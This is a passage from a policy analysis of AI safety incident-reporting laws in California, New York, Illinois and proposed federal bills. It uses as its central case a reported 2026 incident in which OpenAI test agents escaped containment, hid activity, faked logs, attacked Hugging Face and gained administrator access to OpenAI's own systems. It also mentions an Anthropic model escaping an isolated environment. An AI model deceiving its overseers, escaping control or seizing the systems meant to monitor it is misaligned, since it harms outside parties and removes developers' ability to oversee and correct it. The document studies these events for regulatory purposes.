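The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to draw it out. This exclusion applies only to this category of incident, and it doesn't cover evaluations that test for something else. KQED described it too broadly when it wrote that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, as did Mission Local when it described the reporting rules as covering incidents outside an evaluation. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from an isolated environment after a researcher challenged it to. If a test like that invited the model to deceive Anthropic's monitoring, the exclusion would apply. OpenAI, however, was measuring its models' ability to hack and hadn't asked them to mislead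 the company. OpenAI could reply that hackers normally cover their tracks, so a hacking test invites concealment.

The last condition is that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents acted together without human direction, hid some of what they did and attacked an outside company. Agents that behaved this way inside a hospital network or a power company could do far more damage. But these agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that it uses on its released models. It takes some speculation to conclude from this that a single incident could cause 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

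A court could decide this either way. A cautious company would have filed a report, because filing takes one short form and failing to file a required report risks a penalty.

Anthropic's cases are easier. Guru said one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If she meant it was below SB 53's computing threshold, Anthropic would have had no duty to report that case even if someone had been hurt.

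### What the state and the companies said

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of homeland security at OES, told the August 10 hearing that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR and Redwood Research published their findings later that month, so OES may not have known about the faked logs at the time. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, but this incident may still have involved deception of the kind the law covers.

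Lindsay would not classify the incident at the hearing. He said "loss of control" had both technical and legal meanings, and offered to answer when OpenAI had finished its investigation.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A loss of control that injures one person is reportable under the law, though she said it had to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage before the law applied. She was right that a serious cyberattack could fall outside the law, since the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody.

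Senator Wiener's public position hardened over the summer. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, though he did not consider the work finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed, would have covered the incident, and that those who had dismissed the risks it addressed as science fiction "were wrong". SB 1047's outside audits might have exposed weak containment before July, but they would not necessarily have stopped the attack.

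Newsom's spokesperson answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the act's annual review does not have to cover the definition of an incident.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on August 22 to strengthen it. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation as well as after release. Such monitoring would be a more direct response than a new reporting rule to the weakness the attack exposed.

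### Did anyone report voluntarily?

No voluntary report to OES is publicly known. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the statement did not name OES. Anthropic described to legislators, in general terms, the organizations it had notified, and its description did not include OES. OES could have received a confidential report without telling the public.

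SB 53 gives companies little reason to volunteer reports of near misses. The California Legislature summarized the law's public records exemption as covering "a report of a critical safety incident", which may not include near misses. If a company told OES about a harmless escape, a journalist might be able to obtain the report unless another exemption protected it.

### A gap in the definition or a failure of an office?

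The state would probably not have learned of the Hugging Face attack any sooner under a wider definition. OpenAI made its own public disclosure within a week of Hugging Face's announcement, so a report filed within the 15-day limit could still have arrived after the news.

A broader law would have made more difference for incidents that companies kept to themselves, such as the hijacking of the German website, which stayed out of the news for about four months. It might also have given the state an early warning. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. If the law had treated that activity as a reportable loss of control, OES could have received a report by mid-June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OES could not have stopped the tests, but it could have passed the report to the Attorney General, who can issue subpoenas.

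The Legislature chose the narrow definition in September 2025, and OES had no power to widen it. OES also could not have made OpenAI hand over its logs. But it is fair to ask OES to explain how it interprets the deception category, because companies with a similar incident will want to know whether to report it.

The Attorney General's office could begin work without a report because OpenAI had disclosed the attack itself. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* predicted in November 2025 that enforcement of the law would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. The OpenAI case did start with public information, although the resulting suit doesn't cite SB 53.

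Besides money, that suit seeks a court order for OpenAI to stop risky activities like those behind the attack, Barmann reported. "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards," Attorney General Bonta said. Lindsay had told the August hearing that the lesson was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing". The two positions are partly compatible, since a court could require better containment without ending the tests.

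### The state's first responses

Newsom's first response was a program to help the state and its partners use AI to defend against cyberattacks, which he announced on August 10, the day of the hearing. OES director Caroline Thomas Jacobs said it would help her agency "detect threats sooner" (California Governor's Office, 2026).

Guru told the hearing that the program would be based in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the OES unit that also runs the SB 53 portal. Both companies offered to help. Anthropic was already giving California credits and training to use its models, and OpenAI had offered several states, including California, up to $1 million in free use. Closer contact could make companies more willing to warn OES informally. It could also make OES reluctant to antagonize firms whose tools it needs, though there is no sign that such reluctance affected its view of the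 Hugging Face attack.

On September 18, Newsom issued an executive order asking the Government Operations Agency and OES for recommendations on the law by November 16 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). The recommendations were to cover independent checks of companies' safety frameworks, outside safety evaluators, a "kill switch", and reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Some of these ideas came from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

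The order directs state agencies. It does not require OpenAI or anyone else to report any additional incidents, because a governor can't amend a statute by executive order. Newsom raised the possibility of calling a special session of the Legislature to act on the advice.

### What SB 813 and AB 1405 add

Newsom has also signed two laws on outside audits of AI systems. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, provides for independent verification organizations, which are auditors with the expertise to judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum. The September order required agencies to implement both laws faster.

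The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on July 1, describes the bill as it stood before final passage. It would create an AI Standards and Safety Commission within the Business and Consumer Services Agency by July 1, 2027. The commission would publish two kinds of standard:

- **Minimum compliance standards**, for checking whether an AI system meets existing state law.
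- **Advanced safety standards**, for checking whether it substantially exceeds the legal minimum and follows the best emerging practice.

The Governor would appoint five of the seven members. The Attorney General and the president of the California Board of Accountancy, or their designees, would fill the other two seats. The Attorney General would help write the standards, while OES would have no seat, though the commission could consult it. An OES official who noticed the same weakness in several companies' reports could not vote to address it in the standards.

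The July version did not require frontier developers to hire an auditor, and it would give the Attorney General no new penalty. Failing to meet a standard would not, on its own, make a company liable, but a court could still treat a company's decision to ignore a standard as evidence in a case about something else.

If these laws had been fully in effect in July 2026, OpenAI could still have chosen whether to hire a registered auditor to examine its test environment. A registry can help a company find a qualified auditor, but it cannot give that auditor a right to see the logs. METR and Redwood Research also needed OpenAI's permission. OpenAI restricted their work to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

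### The November recommendations

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Judging by the Governor's summary, it went considerably further than SB 53. The agency consulted OES and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

| Power | The law in early December 2026 | The recommendation |
|---|---|---|
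| Receiving incident reports | OES, for four kinds of incident | Companies report more kinds of incident |
| Setting standards | Developers write their own frameworks; SB 813 provides for audit standards | The state sets baseline standards for all AI companies |
| Checking safety | AB 1405 and SB 813 support independent audits; SB 53 requires none | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
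| Ordering a shutdown | No office under SB 53 | The state could order one immediately in an emergency |
| Limiting recursive self-improvement | No office under SB 53 | The state could cap its development and use |
| Seeking SB 53 penalties | Attorney General, against large frontier developers | No change among the main proposals |

Recursive self-improvement means AI that designs its own successors without human input. A company would probably use such a system internally first, so the state's closest existing source of information about it is the internal-use risk summaries that large developers send to OES. If the Legislature adopted a cap, someone would have to read those summaries closely, which SB 53 doesn't require OES to do.

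The Governor's summary gives the new powers to "the state" rather than to particular offices. OES is the obvious office to receive a wider range of reports, and the SB 813 commission is the obvious body to handle standards. The shutdown power is harder to assign. OES works around the clock on emergencies, but it has little expertise in AI and answers to the Governor. The Attorney General is independent of the Governor but normally needs a court order to make a company stop something.

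An emergency shutdown power would have been of little use against the Hugging Face attack, whichever office held it. The agents were active for about two and a half days, and OpenAI realized only later that they were its own, so the state could not have ordered the company to shut them down during the attack. Such a power depends on companies monitoring their models during tests and warning the state within hours, which SB 53 would not have required here.

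All of this remains advice until the Legislature acts, and Becerra, as the next governor, will probably decide whether to sign any bill that follows.

### How much should companies have to report?

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 because the law leaves room for experimentation and bases its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. After July 2026, that argument supports expanding the law at least somewhat, because escapes from test environments are now a demonstrated risk and SB 53 still doesn't require companies to report most of them.

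The companies closest to the incidents have asked for stricter rules. Guru suggested reconsidering the computing threshold, since less capable models had also done dangerous things. Lindsay said OpenAI supported enforceable requirements for risk assessments, testing before release and reports of serious incidents. In June, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that the government block models that fail safety tests, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. Technology trade associations, by contrast, opposed SB 813.

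OES's objection to reporting every cybersecurity incident is partly practical, whether or not the agency meant it that way. OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. If five other developers each had as many, OES would receive about 480 reports, and Newsom's budget requested only two positions for OES's SB 53 work. Many might describe agents that briefly exceeded their permissions inside a company's own network.

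A compromise would require a report whenever a model enters another organization's systems without permission, even if no one is hurt. That rule would cover the Hugging Face attack, the German website and Anthropic's three cases, as long as it also applied to models below the computing threshold. It would spare OES reports of most minor failures inside companies. But it would miss the attack in which, according to the Attorney General, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. That may have been one of the most dangerous incidents of the year, so the rule would also need to cover models that take over the systems meant to control them.

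## How do New York and Illinois divide the same work?

New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws modeled partly on SB 53, but each chose different offices to run its law. In New York, incident reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules. In Illinois, they go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general at the same time. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so neither state has handled reports under them yet.

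| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Rulemaking power | Only to accept an equivalent federal reporting rule | General power to implement the law | No general power |
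| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |
| Public reporting | Annual reports from OES and the Attorney General, from 2027 | Annual report from 2028; list of registered developers | Annual report by January 1, 2029; list of registered developers; redacted audits |

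The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar apart from the Illinois audits. That fairly describes what companies must do. All three states use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the same four kinds of critical safety incident, so the dispute over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack could happen again in New York or Illinois. The laws differ much more in what they allow the state offices to do.

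### Why New York chose a financial regulator

The first version of New York's law resembled the arrangement Illinois has now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to JD Supra, it required companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. That version replaced the original text and moved the law's start date to January 1, 2027.

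MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version moved the reports from the attorney general to the Department of Financial Services to align with California's law. That could explain taking the reports away from the attorney general but not giving them to a financial regulator, since the original version already named an emergency agency similar to OES.

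A more likely reason is that Hochul wanted one office to handle several AI laws. In January 2026 she proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the department to oversee the state's AI regulations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). DIGIT now administers the RAISE Act. The department also has relevant experience, because it already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to report certain cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours.

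### What New York's office can do that OES can't

The most important difference is that the March amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, authorizes DIGIT to adopt regulations to implement the law. DIGIT may also consider requiring companies to send it their safety frameworks and more information, including what they learn after an incident.

In the earlier example of an AI agent that burst a pipe in a data center, a company could satisfy California's law with a two-sentence description of the incident. DIGIT could adopt a rule that every company must explain the cause and the repair within 30 days of its first report. New York's attorney general could then argue that a large developer that sent no explanation had failed to transmit a required document, which carries a penalty.

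It is less clear whether DIGIT could require reports of near misses. The law lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, which sounds broad enough to cover them. But the Legislature defined a critical safety incident narrowly, and a company could argue that DIGIT can't use a regulation to get around that definition.

DIGIT has several smaller advantages over OES:

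- **Control over the schedule.** A large developer that wants to send its internal-use risk summaries less often than every three months needs DIGIT's agreement. In California the company only has to choose a reasonable schedule and tell OES.
- **Clear permission to share.** DIGIT may send both incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. SB 53 does not say whether OES may share the summaries.
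- **A list of companies.** Large developers must register with DIGIT, name their main owners and provide three contacts. DIGIT must publish the list of companies that register, so the public won't have to guess which ones the law covers.
- **Its own income.** The department charges large developers for the cost of administering the law. If six developers split a $3 million budget equally, each would pay $500,000, though the law doesn't explain how to calculate the shares. OES had to request its two positions in the state budget.

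DIGIT can also fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information in its registration, after giving notice and holding a hearing. A year's delay would cost $365,000, which a company with revenue above $500 million could easily afford. But operating a frontier model in New York without registering is also illegal, and few companies would want to do that openly. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for a late incident report.

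The RAISE Act doesn't give DIGIT the power to inspect a company, subpoena its activity logs, order it to shut down a model or reject a weak safety framework. State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 that would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks, but Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

### Who enforces New York's law

New York's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for the same four kinds of violation as in California, but New York's maximum penalty is higher for later violations. A company that failed to send four quarterly risk summaries would face at most $4 million in California. In New York the maximum would be $10 million if the second, third and fourth failures count as subsequent violations. The law doesn't settle whether they do, and the company could argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if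 it happens after a court has already penalized an earlier one.

As in California, the penalties don't cover smaller frontier developers.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026. The unit, called ASSET, also works on digital scams and privacy, and from June 2027 it will enforce new protections for children who use chatbots, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). As in California, the staff who enforce the AI safety law will also have many other duties.

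The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so any protection New York workers have from being fired for a report must come from another law. James still urged AI workers in September to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's existing whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous, as *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) described.

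### Illinois sends reports to the enforcer too

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. It had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk. Like California, Illinois chose an agency that handles both emergencies and homeland security, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. But the act requires developers to send every critical safety incident report to the attorney general as well, and both offices must review it.

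If a company files a report three weeks late in Illinois, the attorney general, who can sue, receives it on the same day as the emergency agency. This removes a weakness in California's arrangement, where the Attorney General may never see a report that suggests a violation. The Illinois attorney general doesn't automatically receive the summaries of risks from internal use, which go only to the emergency agency.

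The disadvantage is that companies may write less in their reports, because the attorney general receives every report and the law doesn't prevent the reports from being used in a lawsuit.

Illinois could have given the attorney general an even larger role. Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate House bill, proposed that the attorney general set up the reporting system for incidents involving both frontier models and chatbots.

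The Illinois emergency agency has some of the same advantages as DIGIT. Large developers must register with it every year and pay its costs, and it can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to register. But it has no general power to write rules, so it would have trouble requiring a company to explain the cause of an incident.

Illinois gives employees clearer protection than California. In Illinois, a covered employee may warn the emergency agency or the attorney general about a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. In California, an engineer who sent that warning to OES instead of the Attorney General might have no protection. Illinois's general whistleblower law also protects other employees who report violations of the AI law in good faith.

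### What the Illinois audits will cover

Starting January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the duty starts. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents.

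The audit report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. The two offices can ask for access to the report, but the company may still make the redactions the law permits, so the offices may know that an auditor found a problem without being able to read the details.

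No California office receives audit reports under SB 53, because the September 2025 amendments removed the audits from the bill. An auditor might have noticed the ambiguous wording in OpenAI's framework before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The audits check compliance only with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, risk summaries and false statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the company hid an incident. The auditor might still find a hidden one, because the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

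### One accident, four recipients

Many incidents will be reportable in all three states. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, which would include most popular chatbots. It doesn't require the incident to happen there.

Suppose the company in the data-center example also offers its model in New York and Illinois. It learns at 10 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, that its agent has injured a technician. Its reports to DIGIT in New York and to the emergency agency and attorney general in Illinois are due by 10 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. Its report to OES in California isn't due until March 16. All three states also require the company to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are still in danger.

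The shorter deadlines may help California get reports sooner, because a company that has already written one for New York has little reason to wait another 12 days before sending it to OES. That report may contain less, however, because engineers will have had only three days to investigate. None of the three laws requires the company to amend it.

The trigger for the deadline also differs. Suppose a customer sends the company convincing evidence of an injury on Monday, but the company's lawyers don't conclude that it was a critical safety incident until Friday. In Illinois the 72 hours start on Monday, when the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief. New York's law starts the clock when the company determines that an incident occurred or when it has enough facts for a reasonable belief. The better reading is that the earlier date counts, since the second trigger would otherwise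 have almost no effect, but a company might argue that it can wait for its lawyers.

Illinois could also weaken the main argument for separating the two offices in California, which is that companies will be more candid with an agency that can't sue them. If a company has to send the same facts to the Illinois attorney general, its lawyers will probably write one cautious description and use it everywhere.

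The states could learn more by comparing the reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT send reports to "other governmental entities", which appears to include OES. California and Illinois may find it harder to reciprocate, because their laws list the recipients and do not mention other states.

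Sharing would also depend on how well each state can keep the reports secret, and the newer laws' confidentiality provisions contain apparent drafting errors. New York's public records exemption for internal-use assessments cites the wrong section of the RAISE Act. Illinois's exemption for employee reports cites section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Courts would probably correct such obvious mistakes, but an employee deciding whether to report a danger might not want to rely on that.

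### How far each state has got

New York is preparing to start this work. DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened its registration portal on November 10 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), and large developers have until January 1 to register. DIGIT's rulemaking power will be useful only if it has staff who can write technical rules and understand developers' answers.

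In Illinois, registration and incident reporting begin in January 2027, but large developers don't need an Illinois framework until 2028. The state's attorney general will therefore have less to enforce in the first year, although companies covered by SB 53 already publish frameworks for California.

New York's annual reports are due starting January 1, 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 1, 2029. Both states' reports must include anonymized information about incidents and may recommend changes to any part of the law. SB 53 doesn't call for such recommendations from OES. A New York official who kept hearing about dangerous escapes that fell just short of the definition could use the annual report to ask legislators to widen it.

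## Who would administer the federal laws proposed to replace SB 53?

Most of the federal proposals would put the US Commerce Department in charge, but they differ on which official would be responsible. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026. It would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security receive incident reports, write rules and license outside verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model. The US Attorney General, and any state attorneys general who chose to take part, could sue for penalties.

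### What the federal government does now

No federal statute requires frontier developers to report AI safety incidents to a particular office, though other laws may cover such an incident. For example, a company listed on a US stock exchange must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident that is material to its business. That rule exists to protect investors, so it would probably not apply if an AI agent escaped a test but cost the company little.

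The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, is the closest thing to a federal AI safety office. It has agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their frontier models for security risks before release, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. Those agreements build on August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that seeks voluntary reviews of the most capable models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the order's title as Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security.

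Testing a model before its release can reveal dangerous abilities, but not what happened inside a company months earlier. A company can tell CAISI about an event like the Hugging Face attack, but no federal law requires it to report one.

### The Great American AI Act draft

In the first week of June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, inviting comments before any bill was formally introduced. The 269-page draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It covered frontier models, workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

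The draft would have made CAISI the regulator and given its director most of the duties that the FRONTIER Act later assigned to the Under Secretary. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows that the draft covered the center in its first subtitle, alongside the definitions. The Commerce Department set up CAISI without an act of Congress and has already renamed it once, so a future Secretary could close it. Writing the center into law would have made it more secure.

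Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, drew opposition from the start. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires companies to disclose summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

Obernolte also had a separate bill to put the center into law. The House Science Committee approved it on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) names the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and gives the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish it. The bill could give a federal regulator a permanent technical staff, but an office that tests models doesn't by itself replace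 a state law that requires companies to report incidents.

### What changed in the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The bill came from one part of the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill dropped CAISI.

| | June discussion draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main administrator | Director of CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
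| Who appoints the administrator | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Money | $100 million a year authorized for three years | No amount authorized; fees cover only registration |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State laws affected | Regulation of AI model development | Frontier AI transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |

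The details about the June administrator and its budget come from *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another post there, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls the shorter reporting deadline "probably a good call" after the events of that week.

The change to preemption won over at least one critic, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge. It now supports the bill because states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. But the July version is stricter about how long the ban lasts. It would remain until Congress repealed it, while the June ban would have expired after three years.

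### An Under Secretary created in one line

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates the position of its main administrator, an under secretary of commerce, in its list of definitions. The Under Secretary "shall be appointed by the Secretary", and the bill does not specify the person's qualifications, term or staff. The President nominates and the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce, as the first LessWrong post points out.

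The arrangement is probably constitutional, because Congress may let the head of a department appoint an "inferior officer", which usually means someone who works under an official the Senate has confirmed. The arrangement also avoids a confirmation process that could take months. But senators would have no formal chance to question the person who would decide what every frontier developer's safety framework must contain.

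Time and money look like bigger problems. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to:

- set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks;
- write rules for licensing verifiers;
- define which changes to a model or framework are important enough to require disclosure;
- open a confidential channel for incident reports and another for reports on catastrophic risk.

If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, all of this would be due by August 28. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and answer the important ones before the rule takes effect, and this office would have to hire its first employees at the same time. The LessWrong post predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office". That seems right for the bill as written, though Congress could provide money in a spending bill, and the Secretary could lend the office people from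 CAISI. The same post, however, describes CAISI as short of resources and mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies the law covers. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those developers.

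### Which companies would have which duties

The bill has three tiers, and each company also owes the duties of the tiers below its own.

| Tier | Test | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Report incidents; publish a transparency report with each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, both over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an annual auditor; send summaries of internal-use risks; register |
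| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, both over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments |

Counting spending as well as revenue is sensible, because a company can build a powerful model long before it has many customers. But a company has to meet both thresholds, so one that had spent $4 billion and earned $30 million would be an ordinary frontier developer, with no duty to publish a framework or to tell the government about risks from using its own models.

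### What companies would have to report, and when

The bill keeps SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the injury requirement from two of them. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds would then require no harm.

A developer would have to report the theft of its model's weights even if the hackers did nothing with them. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have to be reported too, because OpenAI has said its agents escaped its control.

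The bill doesn't define "loss of control", though, and without an injury requirement, much more depends on what the phrase means. An agent that deletes one file after an engineer tells it to stop has arguably escaped control for a moment. As in SB 53, the exclusion for evaluations covers only deception, so a researcher who challenged a model to break out of an isolated environment might have to report that it succeeded. The Under Secretary could write rules about the format and content of reports, but the bill's list of rulemaking powers doesn't include defining an incident.

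A developer would have 72 hours to report, counted from the same point as in Illinois. The report would have to include much the same information as SB 53's form, but the Under Secretary could require more by regulation, such as the cause of the failure or the steps taken to fix it.

The developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction about an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. As in SB 53, the wording lets a company argue that this notice replaces the ordinary report. Congress could fix that by adding a few words requiring both.

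Large developers would also send summaries of the risks from internal use, on the same schedule as in New York. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review "each report" that a developer submits through these channels, which appears to include the summaries.

Employees would get less help. ARI, an advocacy group, criticized the bill because it gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. An employee could use the bill's public reporting channel, but it covers critical safety incidents, not a company's failure to keep the promises in its safety framework. The bill also doesn't protect the employee from being fired.

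### Private verifiers with a public license

The Under Secretary would rely heavily on independent verification organizations, private bodies that would examine very large developers. To get a license, an organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. It could see a developer's systems and unredacted records and speak to the developer's staff. It would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

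These organizations would check whether a company had kept its promises and judge whether its precautions achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model worth $1 billion to its users had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $20 million, and the model would pass easily if only money counted. The comparison is much harder when the possible harm is thousands of deaths and nobody can estimate the probability within a factor of ten. The bill leaves those judgments to the Under Secretary's rules and the verifiers' methods.

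After each assessment, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The Under Secretary would receive the opinion within 30 days of the assessment, and could demand an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident.

But the bill doesn't directly require a developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The penalties cover refusing access, missing a report or making a material misrepresentation. A company could honestly write that it disagreed with the recommendations and intended to do little about them. If the verifier replied that this was inadequate, the Under Secretary would have a detailed record of the problem but no power to order the company to fix it.

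A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection could persuade more organizations to apply for licenses, since few insurers would want to cover a disaster on that scale. It would also remove one of an auditor's usual reasons to be careful, leaving the possible loss of a license as the main deterrent to careless work.

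### How the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce would hold the power to issue emergency orders, which could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. An order would generally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

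The Secretary could begin with a provisional order on the basis of a preliminary determination. The company would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Here is how the dates could work for an order served on March 1, 2028:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The provisional order takes effect |
| March 11 | Last day for the company to request an expedited hearing |
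| April 10 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the company applied on March 11 |
| April 12 | The Secretary issues a final order, with written findings |
| July 11 | The final order expires, unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

If the Secretary didn't issue a final order, the provisional one would lapse on April 15. The company generally couldn't ask a court to lift a provisional order, although it could bring a constitutional challenge. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

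Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The bill's penalties for a late report are much lighter.

An order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is defined as any "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is itself defined as a foreseeable possibility of great harm, so a Secretary could argue that the risk is "present" as soon as the dangerous model exists, even if any harm is years away. A court might reject that argument because it gives the word "imminent" almost no effect.

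The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give companies some protection against improvised government action, but if the Secretary were unwilling to act, the rest of the federal government could have few options.

### Who could sue a company

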